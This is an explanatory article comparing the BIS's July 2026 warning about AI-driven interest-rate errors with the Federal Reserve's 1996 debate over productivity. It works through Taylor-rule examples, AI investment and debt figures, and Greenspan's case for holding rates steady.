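# The July 2026 BIS warning on AI and interest-rate errors, compared with the Federal Reserve's productivity debate of the 1990s

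## How central banks set interest rates from quantities they cannot observe

When a new technology may be raising productivity, a central bank cannot tell from economic theory alone whether to hold, cut or raise its interest rate, because a technology boom can increase both what an economy is able to produce and what its households and firms want to buy. On 28 July 2026, four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned in *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) that the artificial intelligence (AI) boom raises the risk of setting rates too low or too high. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) faced a similar decision in 1996. It left its rate at 5.25% while unemployment fell, because its chairman, Alan Greenspan, believed that information technology had enlarged the economy's capacity (Kevin Kliesen and David Wheelock, *Guiding Monetary Policy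 during a Productivity Boom*, St. Louis Fed, 2026). Fed officials, academics and commentators compare the AI boom with the 1990s, but the BIS economists do not mention that decade.

### Who sets the rate, and what the rate does

The BIS is a bank and research organisation for central banks, based in Basel, Switzerland. Sixty-three central banks and monetary authorities belong to it, according to its *Overview*. It helps them manage their foreign exchange and gold reserves, hosts their committees and employs economists who study their problems. It does not set any country's interest rate. The July bulletin carries a notice that its views are the authors' own.

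In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. Its voters are the members of the Fed's Board of Governors, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and four of the other 11 regional bank presidents, who rotate through one-year terms. The remaining presidents join the discussion but don't vote. Congress has asked the Fed to promote maximum employment and stable prices, and the Committee interprets stable prices as inflation of 2% a year. It first published that target in 2012, so it had no official numerical target for inflation in 1996.

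A central bank's policy rate is the short-term interest rate it sets. In the United States, the FOMC votes on a target for the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow reserves from one another overnight. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, an explainer for the public, describes how a change in the policy rate affects the rest of the economy. Banks quickly pass the change on to short-term and floating-rate loans. Rates on mortgages and corporate bonds respond more to where people expect the policy rate to go over the following years. Share prices, house prices and the dollar move too. When rates fall, families buy more cars and appliances on credit, and firms go ahead with investments that looked marginally unprofitable before. When rates rise, both spend less. If total demand exceeds what the economy can supply, unemployment can fall to an unsustainable level and inflation can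 rise. If demand falls short, unemployment tends to rise and inflation tends to fall.

The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, is what matters to a borrower. A firm that borrows at 5% while prices rise by 3% a year pays about 2% in real terms. A central bank that holds its policy rate steady while inflation rises therefore in effect makes credit cheaper.

### Three quantities behind the decision

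Statistical agencies publish inflation and unemployment figures every month, but neither shows whether a policy rate of 5% is high or low for the economy at the time. To judge that, a central bank must estimate three other quantities.

Potential output is what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. It grows when people work more hours and when each hour yields more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Some of its growth comes from giving each worker more equipment, and some from better skills. The rest comes from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. An accounting firm that buys every clerk a faster computer raises its labour productivity through capital. If it then finds a way to produce more with the same clerks and computers, the gain counts as TFP.

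The split affects how long a productivity surge will last. Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes much of the recovery in US productivity since the pandemic to firms' spending on automation. Musalem (2026) argues in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that growth from that source is less likely to persist.

Statistical agencies measure output and hours, but the underlying trend in productivity is hard to see. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), John Williams, who heads the New York Fed, notes that year-on-year productivity growth in the United States has swung between minus 2% and 7% around an average of just over 2%. As a result, a shift in the trend can take years to tell apart from ordinary noise, even if it looks obvious in hindsight, which Williams calls "the recognition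 problem". Agencies also revise the figures, often by enough to change the conclusions drawn from them.

The natural rate of unemployment, or NAIRU ("non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment"), is the rate below which inflation tends to rise. Some unemployment remains even in a healthy economy, because people are between jobs or lack the skills that employers want. Economists infer the natural rate largely from how inflation behaves, and their estimates change. Many projections of it fell by about a percentage point in the years after 2013, according to *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (Powell, 2018), a speech Jerome Powell gave as Fed chairman. Unemployment had dropped below the old estimates and inflation had changed little, so analysts concluded that the estimates had been too high.

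The natural rate of interest (r*, pronounced "r star") is the real interest rate at which demand matches the economy's capacity and inflation is stable. A policy rate restrains spending if it leaves the real rate above r* and stimulates spending if it leaves the real rate below r*. If firms and households want to borrow more, r* rises, and a policy rate that was neutral begins to stimulate spending even if the central bank hasn't changed it.

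New technology makes all three quantities harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* lists it with demographic change among the forces that shift resources between industries and so make these estimates less certain. The BIS economists apply the same reasoning to AI, which they think may change the natural rates of interest and unemployment.

### A simple rule, worked through

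A formula makes the dependence visible:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + (natural unemployment − actual unemployment)

This is a version of the Taylor rule. In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a short equation came close to the Fed's actual decisions between 1987 and 1992. His equation used 0.5 times the percentage gap between output and potential output, where the formula above uses the unemployment gap. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* explains the substitution using an empirical regularity known as Okun's law. When output is one percentage point above potential, unemployment tends to be about half a point below its natural rate, so half the output gap is about equal to the unemployment gap.

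The first two terms, r* plus inflation, give the policy rate that would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy. The third raises the rate when inflation is above 2% and lowers it when inflation is below 2%. If inflation goes from 2% to 3%, the formula raises the policy rate by 1.5 percentage points, so the real rate rises by half a point. If the policy rate rose by less than inflation, the real rate would fall just as inflation picked up. The last term raises the policy rate when unemployment is below its natural rate and lowers it when unemployment is above.

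The formula is an illustration here, and the Fed does not set rates by it. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, lists it among four rules that policymakers regularly consult and explains that the FOMC does not strictly follow any of them. Taylor wrote in 1993 that following a rule mechanically was not practical.

Suppose inflation is 3%, unemployment is 5.2% and r* is 2%. These numbers resemble those of 1996, when inflation was about 3% and the Fed's staff put natural unemployment between 5.5% and 6%. If natural unemployment is 5.75%, the midpoint of that range, the policy rate is 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.55 = 6.05%. Now suppose new technology has let the economy run with less unemployment than before, so that natural unemployment is really 5.0%. The last term changes from 0.55 to −0.2, and the policy rate falls to 5.3%.

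With the same published inflation and unemployment, a committee with a rate of 5.25%, as the FOMC had in 1996, would raise it by about three quarters of a point if it used the higher estimate of natural unemployment and leave it roughly unchanged if it used the lower one. If natural unemployment were lower still, at 4.5%, the formula would give a rate of 4.8%, and there would be a case for a cut.

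The example has so far kept r* at 2%. But the boom that lowers natural unemployment may also raise r* by making people expect higher incomes and firms more eager to invest. If r* rises to 2.75%, the formula's result returns to its original 6.05%.

| Natural unemployment | r* | Policy rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | 2.0% | 6.05% |
| 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5.0% | 2.75% | 6.05% |
| 5.75% | 2.75% | 6.8% |

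A productivity boom can thus move unobservable quantities that have opposite effects on the policy rate. Two officials who agree about the technology may therefore disagree about rates, because one is focusing on natural unemployment and potential output, which suggest rates can stay low, and the other on r*, which suggests they must rise. The policy rate is highest in the last row of the table, where the boom has increased borrowing and spending but has not yet lowered natural unemployment. The BIS economists also raise the possibility that AI will increase natural unemployment, because workers who lose their jobs may lack the skills that new jobs require.

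The formula's weights also matter. The "balanced-approach" rule, a variant on the Fed's list, doubles the response to unemployment. With r* at 2%, it gives an interest rate of 6.6% if natural unemployment is 5.75% and 5.1% if it is 5.0%. The same disagreement about natural unemployment therefore changes the rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.75 under the first formula.

When Fed chairman Kevin Warsh announced a rate rise on 16 September 2026, he put unemployment at about 4.1% and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, at about 3.2% (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). The St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* (2026) records FOMC members' median estimate of longer-run unemployment, a stand-in for the natural rate, as 4.2% in March. With these figures, the same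 formula gives a policy rate of 3.9% plus r*. The September rise took the actual rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%, and Warsh announced on 28 October that the Committee had kept it there. By the formula, that range is right if r* is close to zero and too low if r* is 1% or 2%.

### Too loose and too tight

A central bank that misjudges these quantities can set its rate too low for the economy's true condition, which makes policy too loose, or too high, which makes it too tight. Aldasoro and colleagues call both errors "policy miscalibration". They write that policy will be too loose if central banks overestimate the improvement in supply or underestimate the rise in demand. In the formula, the first mistake means underestimating natural unemployment, and the second means underestimating r*.

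The formula can also be used to estimate how far an uncorrected error would push inflation from its target. Suppose the committee keeps believing r* is 2% when it is really 2.75%. The economy can settle only where the real policy rate equals the true r* and unemployment equals its natural rate. At that unemployment rate, the formula sets the real policy rate at 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2), which equals 2.75 when inflation is 3.5%, or 1.5 percentage points above the target. Estimating natural unemployment 0.75 points too low has the same result, and errors of the same size in the other direction leave inflation at 0.5%. In practice a committee would see inflation drifting and revise its estimates, so these figures describe a mistake that nobody corrects for years.

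Loose policy does more damage if the public stops believing that inflation will come back down. Workers and firms then set wages and prices in expectation of higher inflation, and lenders demand higher interest rates to compensate. This happened in the 1970s, when the Fed overestimated productivity growth and the economy's potential. Bringing inflation under control took a severe recession and a period of very high interest rates. Musalem points out that rates stayed high long after inflation had begun to fall, because the Fed had lost credibility.

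Policy that is too tight reduces employment and output. Powell described the danger as "needlessly shortening the expansion". According to his speech, a natural unemployment rate one percentage point lower meant about 1.6 million more Americans in work when unemployment was at its longer-run level. On that measure, a committee that estimates the natural rate at 5.75% when it is 5.0%, and steers unemployment to its estimate, keeps about 1.2 million people out of work for no benefit. A larger mistake could cause a recession, as Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* noted in its account of the bulletin.

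High interest rates may also slow the technology itself, since firms' spending on research and new equipment depends partly on borrowing costs. Musalem accepts that link, but he thinks it takes "a lot of faith" to keep rates low for that reason. Setting rates too high is harder to detect afterwards than an inflationary mistake, because official statistics show a rise in prices within months but don't record the goods an economy could have produced and didn't.

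## The BIS bulletin of July 2026 and its evidence

Aldasoro and colleagues published the warning as BIS Bulletin 130, which runs to six pages plus an annex of charts. They argue that AI has already added measurably to spending, while its contribution to what economies can produce is still mostly a forecast. A central bank that sees output growing quickly therefore cannot tell how much of the growth is extra demand and how much is extra capacity.

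The bulletin gives its authors' views, not the BIS's, but those views are close to what BIS management has said. The authors thank the general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, for his comments, and he relied on their figures in a September speech in Mumbai, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026).

### What AI has added to demand

Spending on data centres, the computers inside them and the factories that make IT hardware has risen to 0.8% of GDP in the United States. The figure for Australia is over 1%, but the two do not measure quite the same thing. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues explain in their *Online annex* that the Australian series counts all capital spending on buildings and equipment by the information, media and telecommunications industries, which would include a new television studio.

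These are small shares of an economy, but they have grown fast enough to affect its growth rate. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its Annual Economic Report, cites estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Those estimates presumably define AI investment more broadly, because total spending on data centres and hardware plants is only 0.8% of GDP, and only the yearly increase in that spending adds to growth. American firms also import much of the equipment, and spending on imports does not add to American output.

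Industry participants expect worldwide AI investment to rise from about $500 billion today to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion in 2030. The lower estimate comes from Goldman Sachs and the upper one from Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips that much of this money would buy.

Trade spreads the boom unevenly to other countries. Exports of goods with high AI content have grown faster than any others, and much of the increase comes from higher prices. US export prices for these goods rose markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or barely moved. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore sell semiconductors and related hardware, and their export prices have risen more than their import prices. The same volume of exports therefore buys more imports, which economists call a terms-of-trade gain. As a result, national income in these countries has grown much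 more than real GDP, which measures the volume of production. A central bank there that judged demand from real GDP alone would miss some of the new purchasing power.

The gain is also concentrated in a few companies. Five firms accounted for 43% of South Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Terms of trade have weakened for the countries that buy these exports to equip the data centres they are building.

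Rising share prices add to demand through the wealth effect, the extra spending by households whose assets have gained value. AI firms' share of the US stock market's value rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, though this does not show how much richer households have become. The BIS also reports that American households' equity wealth has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, but much of that rise came before the AI boom. Aldasoro and colleagues think the gains have supported consumption, notably in the United States and to a lesser extent in the euro area, but they do not estimate by how much. Investment seems to matter more so far, since their annex finds that consumption tended to shrink as a share of GDP in the countries best prepared for AI.

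### From cash to debt

AI firms once paid for most of this construction out of earnings, but their capital spending has since outgrown their cash flow, and they have begun to borrow. They raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Bond issuance by all nonfinancial companies grew more slowly, from about $2.1 trillion to about $3.0 trillion, so the AI firms' share rose from just under 4% to about 8%.

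They also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies without a bank or a public bond sale. Outstanding loans of this kind to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, and their share of all private credit rose from less than 2% to 8%. The AI-related category is loose and includes companies that the data provider PitchBook files under "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech", so some of this growth would have happened without generative AI.

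*Financing the AI boom*, an earlier BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), concluded that the size of the planned investment would force firms to change how they financed it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are set to spend over a trillion dollars in 2025 and 2026 combined. The BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul offers a reason why they may be spending too much. In a paper that PYMNTS covered in *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, he models the industry as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each firm spends heavily to avoid being left out, and together they commit more than they can expect to earn back. In a simulation that the BIS took from this work, the industry's total surplus shrinks as spending rises, and it can become negative if AI proves half as productive as investors expected.

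Some of the financing is also circular. A chip maker buys a stake in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory commits to buying that company's chips for several years. Part of the revenue the chip maker then reports is money it invested itself. Companies often disclose the terms of such deals poorly, and Hernández de Cos described much of the sector's financing as "opaque and interconnected".

Debt ties the AI boom to credit markets, which makes a mistake over interest rates more damaging. The BIS warns that if inflation forced central banks to raise rates, the increase could cause asset prices to fall sharply after a long period of risk-taking. Disappointing returns from AI could also start the trouble. Builders and suppliers would lose the income they use to service their loans, lenders would become more cautious with companies unrelated to AI, and a policy rate that had suited the boom would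 suddenly be too high.

### Half a percentage point a year

The supply-side evidence begins with experiments on single tasks. Across studies of coding, consulting, writing and customer support, generative AI raised productivity by between 10% and 65%, according to Hernández de Cos, and less experienced workers often gained the most. These gains do not carry over to the whole economy, because most jobs contain tasks that AI does not speed up. A firm that saves its programmers' time must also find other work for them before it produces more. Firms may also have to reorganise and retrain, so measured productivity can stay flat or dip before it improves, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

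Aldasoro and colleagues collected six estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity growth: four for the United States, one for the euro area and one for the G7 countries. The median is an extra 0.48 percentage points a year, which they round to half a point. All six lie between zero and one percentage point, with Goldman Sachs economists at the high end and the economist Daron Acemoglu at the low end. Two of the six come from overlapping groups at the OECD. The estimates are projections, and the median would change if they had chosen a slightly different set of papers.

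Misjudging AI's effect on potential growth by half a percentage point a year is enough to matter for interest rates. Suppose a central bank assumes that AI is adding 0.5% a year to potential output when it is adding nothing. After three years, the bank would overestimate potential output by about 1.5%. The original Taylor rule lowers the policy rate by half of any such error, so the rate would be about 0.75 points too low if the bank's estimate of r* did not change. If the bank instead assumed no gain when AI was adding 0.5% a year, the rate would be about 0.75 points too high.

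Three years of data might not show which bank was right, because a half-point shift is hard to distinguish from the yearly swings that Williams described.

### Evidence from countries and industries

To look for effects that have already occurred, Aldasoro and colleagues compare countries by their scores on the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI preparedness index. The index rates 174 countries, as they stood in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has four equally weighted parts: a country's digital networks; its workers' skills and labour market rules; its innovation and ties to other economies; and its legal and ethical framework. A high score means that a country is well placed to adopt AI, whether or not its firms have done so.

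Countries that scored higher in 2023 have since had faster growth in labour productivity and business investment. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment also rose by 0.75 percentage points on average in high-scoring countries, while it stayed flat in low-scoring ones.

The scores date from 2023, so the later changes in productivity and unemployment cannot have caused them, but other factors may have caused both the scores and the changes. Rich countries with skilled workers and good digital networks score well on the index, and they differ from other countries in their industries, their exposure to trade and energy shocks, and the interest rates their central banks set after the pandemic. Any of these differences could have raised unemployment without AI. The samples are also small. The comparison of business investment, for example, uses 14 advanced economies.

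The US evidence is a comparison of industries by their exposure to AI, measured as the share of data scientists among their employees in the third quarter of 2024. From late 2023 to late 2025, employment in highly exposed industries grew by about 0.8 percentage points less than in the others. This measure picks out industries that depend heavily on data analysis, where hiring may have slowed for other reasons, such as higher borrowing costs or excessive hiring in earlier years. The measure may also miss industries where many workers use chatbots but few build models.

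The BIS found that exposed industries also had faster productivity growth. The two results are not fully independent, because productivity is output divided by labour. An industry that stops hiring while its sales hold up will record a productivity gain, whatever its reason for not hiring.

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger test. It covers 56 economies and 16 industries, and finds that industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries that were better prepared for it. A nationwide recession or rate rise would produce this pattern only if it favoured the exposed industries. On this basis, the bulletin's annex estimates that AI's short-run contribution to growth is 0.42 percentage points higher in advanced economies than in Cambodia, the least prepared country in the sample, and 0.24 points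 higher in emerging economies on average. Better-prepared countries may still have had other advantages in the same industries, such as a larger technology sector to begin with.

There is little direct evidence of job losses. The bulletin describes displacement as limited, with early signs in call centres and business service centres. In a sample of recent earnings calls, nearly 80% of firms mentioned plans to automate more of their production and reduce their need for labour. However, a language model classified the transcripts, and executives have reason to sound ambitious about AI when they speak to investors.

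Aldasoro and colleagues are also unclear about whether AI is already raising the natural rate of unemployment through a skills mismatch, which would leave vacancies open while people looked for work. They plot vacancies against unemployment, a relationship known as the Beveridge curve, and find a steeper curve in countries better prepared for AI. In the bulletin they read the steeper curve as consistent with a worsening match between workers and jobs, but in the annex they associate weaker matching with the less prepared countries and their flatter curve. With seven countries in each group, the charts contain too little data to show which reading is correct.

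### Two possible errors

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude from this evidence that AI could raise inflation before lowering it, though they do not say when the change would come. Firms are already buying chips, electricity and construction work, and shareholders are spending some of their gains, whereas productivity improvements will take time to spread. Standard economic models also tend to predict inflation at first, because households that expect higher incomes spend more in advance. Any effect on prices so far appears modest. Aldasoro and colleagues add that the initial inflation could be weaker or turn into disinflation if workers fear for their jobs and save more, or if productivity improves faster than expected.

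The bulletin warns central banks about mistakes in both directions but explains one at greater length. It describes how policy could become too loose if a central bank misjudged either supply or demand. It then gives half a sentence to the opposite risk, "unnecessarily restrictive conditions", without explaining the causes. A central bank would make this mistake if it mistook new capacity for overheating, or if it raised rates to restrain an investment boom that was about to end anyway. The bulletin does not say which error is more likely or more harmful, and it does not discuss any particular central bank's policy rate.

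They suggest that a "gradual and data-dependent approach" may help, meaning small changes in rates and close attention to new figures. This is hard to follow in full because, by their own argument, AI makes the figures harder to interpret. Hernández de Cos had a different emphasis in September, when he said central banks would need more agility, measurement and judgement.

Most press coverage of the bulletin did not say whether central banks were more likely to set interest rates too high or too low. The trade publication Central Banking ran the headline *Monetary policy missteps more likely amid AI boom*. In *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, Marc Jones of Reuters wrote that central banks could mistake AI investment for overheating or miss strong demand hidden by productivity gains. Axios also described both errors. Jones reported that the BIS had made no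 policy recommendations, although the bulletin does give advice on gradualism.

金融界's *“央行的央行”警告：AI正成为利率决策的干扰项* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie, described only the danger of rates that are too low and called this miscalibration the greatest hidden risk to monetary policy worldwide. The bulletin contains no such ranking. Another Chinese outlet, 财联社, asked in the headline of its report, *暗示美联储？国际清算银行：AI时代通胀趋势难辨 小心政策失当！* (2026), whether the BIS was hinting at the Fed, whose two-day July meeting began on the day of publication. Warsh had argued that AI would make room for rate cuts, so readers who knew his view could easily take a warning about misjudged productivity as a warning against cutting.

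### Long-run scenarios for r*

The bulletin covers the next few years. The BIS had looked further ahead in its Annual Economic Report, published on 28 June, using a model that Rungcharoenkitkul later set out in a working paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026). In the model, production consists of many tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and the owners spend a smaller share of any extra income. A firm pays to automate another task only if it expects enough future sales to recover the cost. The model produces four outcomes, depending on how many tasks AI can perform and how far innovation depends on consumer demand.

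| Scenario | Growth of output | r* |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at its trend of 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Higher by a constant margin, permanently | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating as AI improves itself | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

r* rises with productivity in this model because new equipment earns a higher return, which makes firms willing to pay more to borrow. The demand bottleneck begins in the same way. As automation proceeds, however, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who put much of it into more AI. Productive capacity expands while the number of customers with money to spend shrinks. Eventually firms foresee that automating the next task will not pay, and they stop. Growth slows for lack of buyers, even though the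 technology could do more.

Other economists expect the limit to come from supply. The BIS cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output depends on the task that improves most slowly, so a few jobs that only humans can do limit the whole economy. It also cites Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who think today's economies are still limited in this way and self-sustaining growth is still only a possibility.

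In three of the four scenarios r* rises at first, so a central bank that correctly detected the increase would still not know whether it was permanent, a further difficulty that the bulletin does not spell out. If the bank raised its estimate of r* and the economy then ran into the demand bottleneck, its policy would become too tight even if it left its interest rate unchanged. The BIS says the outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition cuts the industry's margins and how fast AI equipment becomes obsolete. Nobody can measure these well yet. The BIS compares the values of r* that the scenarios imply for 2040, which is too distant to guide a decision about this year's rate, and draws the modest conclusion that monetary policy should hold up across a wide range of outcomes.

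### Earlier investment booms

The same report compares AI with four investment booms: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, US industry in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. The BIS argues that in each boom a real technological advance attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify, and that the eventual fall in investment caused a recession. Fortune (2026) opened its article on the report with this comparison.

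The four cases were all chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often such booms end in recession. The accompanying chart also makes AI look more extreme than a like-for-like comparison would. It plots capital spending by a handful of AI companies from 2023, but investment across a whole country for the railways and the 1920s. Spending by the firms that lead a boom nearly always grows faster than a national total.

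The BIS has a better argument for expecting a large effect if the AI boom ends in a crash. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, so the same fall in share prices would reduce their spending by more. Hernández de Cos repeated this point and the list of past booms in Mumbai, and added that he was not predicting a bust. He and the annual report both use the dotcom boom as an example of overinvestment, but neither discusses how the Fed set interest rates during it.

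## Why the Federal Reserve held rates in 1996

In the summer of 1996, the FOMC's policy rate was 5.25%. The committee had raised the rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and early 1995 to prevent higher inflation, and had then cut it three times. The Federal Reserve said the last two cuts, in December 1995 and January 1996, were meant to keep the real interest rate from rising as inflation fell, and to avoid needless slack in an economy that seemed to be slowing.

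The economy sped up instead. By August unemployment had dropped to 5.1%, below the staff's estimate of the natural rate, but the Committee held its policy rate steady until March 1997. Most of the reasons for waiting in its meeting records are more ordinary than the usual explanation, which is that Greenspan had recognised a productivity boom that the official statistics had missed. The records support part of that explanation.

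### Greenspan's hypothesis, 1992 to 1995

By 1996, Greenspan had been asking about productivity for four years. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces his thinking through the Committee's verbatim transcripts. In August 1992 he asked David Stockton, a Fed staff economist, whether labour productivity might be growing faster than the staff's trend estimate of 1% a year. Stockton replied that productivity usually jumps early in a recovery, because firms get more out of their existing workers before they hire new ones. He recalled that many people had mistaken such a rebound for a faster trend after the recession of the early 1980s. He said a faster trend was possible this time, "but I wouldn't bet on it at this point".

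That December Greenspan gave the Committee two explanations for the recent productivity gains. The first, from Stockton, was that firms had used workers and machines inefficiently during the recession and were now using them better, which would raise productivity only until they were fully using what they had. The second was that productivity's trend growth rate had risen. Greenspan suggested that businesses had bought computers for years with little benefit because they lacked the software to use them, and that the software had now arrived. He cited Microsoft's share price and a breakfast with manufacturers. One of them, an old friend, came from a company that used to sell electric motors to steel mills and now thought in terms of complete computer systems for running a factory. Greenspan also cautioned that managers might be avoiding new hires because of medical and training costs, which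 would make the change look bigger than it was.

The official figures soon stopped supporting Greenspan's view. In August 1993 a Fed governor, Wayne Angell, complained that he could not understand how business productivity could fall for two quarters in a row while manufacturing productivity rose at 4.5% to 5%. "Something is wrong with the data system," Greenspan replied a month later. He thought productivity could not be falling while unemployment fell and the working week lengthened. This inference is weak, because productivity falls when hours grow faster than output. Greenspan conceded that he might seem to be bending the figures to suit the policy he preferred.

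By the end of 1994 Greenspan had found a historical parallel in work on electrification by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. Factory owners who first replaced steam with electricity kept their old layouts, with machines lined up along shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Greenspan thought firms were at a similar point with computers.

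Alan Greenspan put the argument to the FOMC at length on 19 December 1995. He said that firms were spending heavily on computer technology, that much of the money was wasted, and that they had not yet reorganised large parts of their business around it. He gave several reasons why the statistics did not show the benefit, "the most important of which is that the data are lousy". Statisticians counted a blast furnace as investment, for example, but not the training a company gave its own staff. He called this a hypothesis, said that nobody could be sure of it for perhaps five to ten years, and admitted that he did not know what it implied for interest rates.

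The other part of his case was that American companies were reporting strong profits. When wages are rising and prices are not, a company can widen its margin by getting more output from each hour of work. But margins can also widen because wages are growing slowly or interest bills are falling, so high profits were only suggestive evidence of productivity gains.

The two halves of the argument are also hard to reconcile. David's history explains why a new technology might show no gains for years. In that case, the official figures could be right and the extra capacity was still to come. But a central bank that expects productivity to rise in 2000 has no reason to tolerate lower unemployment in 1996. Greenspan's case for tolerating it depended on the gains having already arrived and the statisticians having missed them.

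### A study of the service industries

In 1996 Alan Greenspan asked two of the Board's economists to look for the missing productivity gains, sector by sector. In *Decomposition of productivity and unit costs*, Corrado and Slifman (1996) subtracted the output and hours of corporations from the official totals for American nonfarm business. This left sole proprietors and partnerships, which made up a little under a quarter of the total. Service businesses such as law firms and medical practices earned nearly half of this group's income. Corrado and Slifman then divided output by hours to calculate each group's productivity.

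| Annual growth in output per hour | 1973–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm business | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Manufacturing corporations | 2.0% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Other nonfinancial corporations | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unincorporated businesses | −1.9% | −0.5% | −0.5% |

These figures showed unincorporated businesses getting less efficient for more than two decades. A second breakdown, by industry, showed output per hour falling by 2.8% a year in legal services and 1.8% in health services between 1977 and 1994. Firms with such declines should have been going bankrupt, yet their owners' share of the income had held up. The accounts balanced only because they showed unincorporated businesses raising their prices by 6.7% a year since 1976, compared with 4% for corporations.

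Corrado and Slifman thought it more likely that the price figures were wrong. Statisticians estimate the growth of real output by subtracting price increases from the growth of revenue. If a law firm bills 5% more than last year and the price index for legal work also rose 5%, the firm's measured output has not grown. But if the index missed an improvement in the service and lawyers' true prices rose only 3%, the firm's output actually grew by about 2%. As a test, the two economists assumed that productivity had been flat in the service industries where the figures showed it falling. With that change, total productivity growth over the two decades was almost half a percentage point a year higher, and inflation was lower by the same amount.

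Greenspan wrote in 2007 that this study was his key evidence against colleagues who wanted to raise rates immediately. It supported his case less than he implied. Correcting an error that statisticians had been making since the 1970s would raise measured growth in earlier years as well as in the 1990s, so it would not show that growth had accelerated. The correction would not reveal spare capacity either, because it would raise estimates of what the economy was producing and what it could produce by the same amount. The staff had estimated the natural rate of unemployment from how inflation behaved at different unemployment rates, and a constant error in measured inflation would not change that relationship.

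The study weakened the official figures as evidence against Greenspan, because statisticians who could not measure productivity at law firms might also miss a real change. It also contained a hint of a recent change. The national accounts estimate total production in two ways, by adding up spending and by adding up incomes. Between 1993 and the second quarter of 1996, the income estimate grew by over $100 billion more than the spending estimate. Productivity had grown by 1.2% a year since 1990 when measured by income, compared with 0.9% when measured by spending.

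### The case for raising rates

Most forecasters had the opposite worry. The Congressional Budget Office expected unemployment to settle at 6%, which CEPR, a Washington think tank, describes as the consensus estimate of the natural rate. According to a later CEPR article (2016), the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein put the natural rate at 6.23% when unemployment was 5.4%. Nobody could estimate it that precisely, but the article says he thought the chance that he was wrong was "quite low".

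Laurence Meyer and Alice Rivlin, who joined the Fed's Board that June, held similar views. At their confirmation hearings, Meyer had said that the economy was basically at capacity, and Rivlin that unemployment of 5.5% was as low as the economy could sustain. *Inside the FOMC*, an extract from Meyer's memoir, describes his first meeting, in July. Michael Prell, who ran the staff's domestic forecast, told the Committee that the economy had grown at about 3% in the first half of the year while potential output was growing at 2%. If that continued, unemployment would fall further, workers would win bigger pay rises and firms would pass the cost on in their prices. Greenspan replied that computers and communications technology might be letting the economy run faster than before. Meyer was not convinced. He had expected to hear this argument from politicians, who liked the idea of a "New Economy",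 and was surprised by how strongly the chairman believed it.

Some data pointed to the sequence that Prell feared. Average hourly earnings had risen 3.4% in the year to August, the fastest pace since 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance*. Consumer price inflation was 3.2%, up from 2.5% in 1995, though food and energy accounted for much of the increase. The yield on 30-year government bonds had gone from 6% to about 7%, which suggested that investors expected more inflation. Sung Won Sohn, an economist at Norwest, a bank in Minneapolis, argued that a rate rise to 5.5% would have done little harm and shown that the Fed was paying attention.

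With inflation at 3% and r* at 2% as before, the simple policy rule gives a policy rate of 5.25% at August's unemployment rate only if natural unemployment was 4.85%, well below the staff's range of 5.5% to 6%.

Greenspan also faced pressure from the reserve banks. Shortly before the September meeting, Reuters reported a leak that eight of their 12 presidents had asked for higher rates, and the Fed reportedly called in the FBI to find the source. Only five of the 12 had a vote that year. Tran (1996), in *How the Fed helped the US*, noted that Greenspan, whom the public knew as an inflation hawk, was now holding off the hawks. According to the St. Louis Fed's history of the episode, which cites Ben Bernanke, a later Fed chairman, a "substantial minority" of the Committee favoured tighter policy in the second half of 1996.

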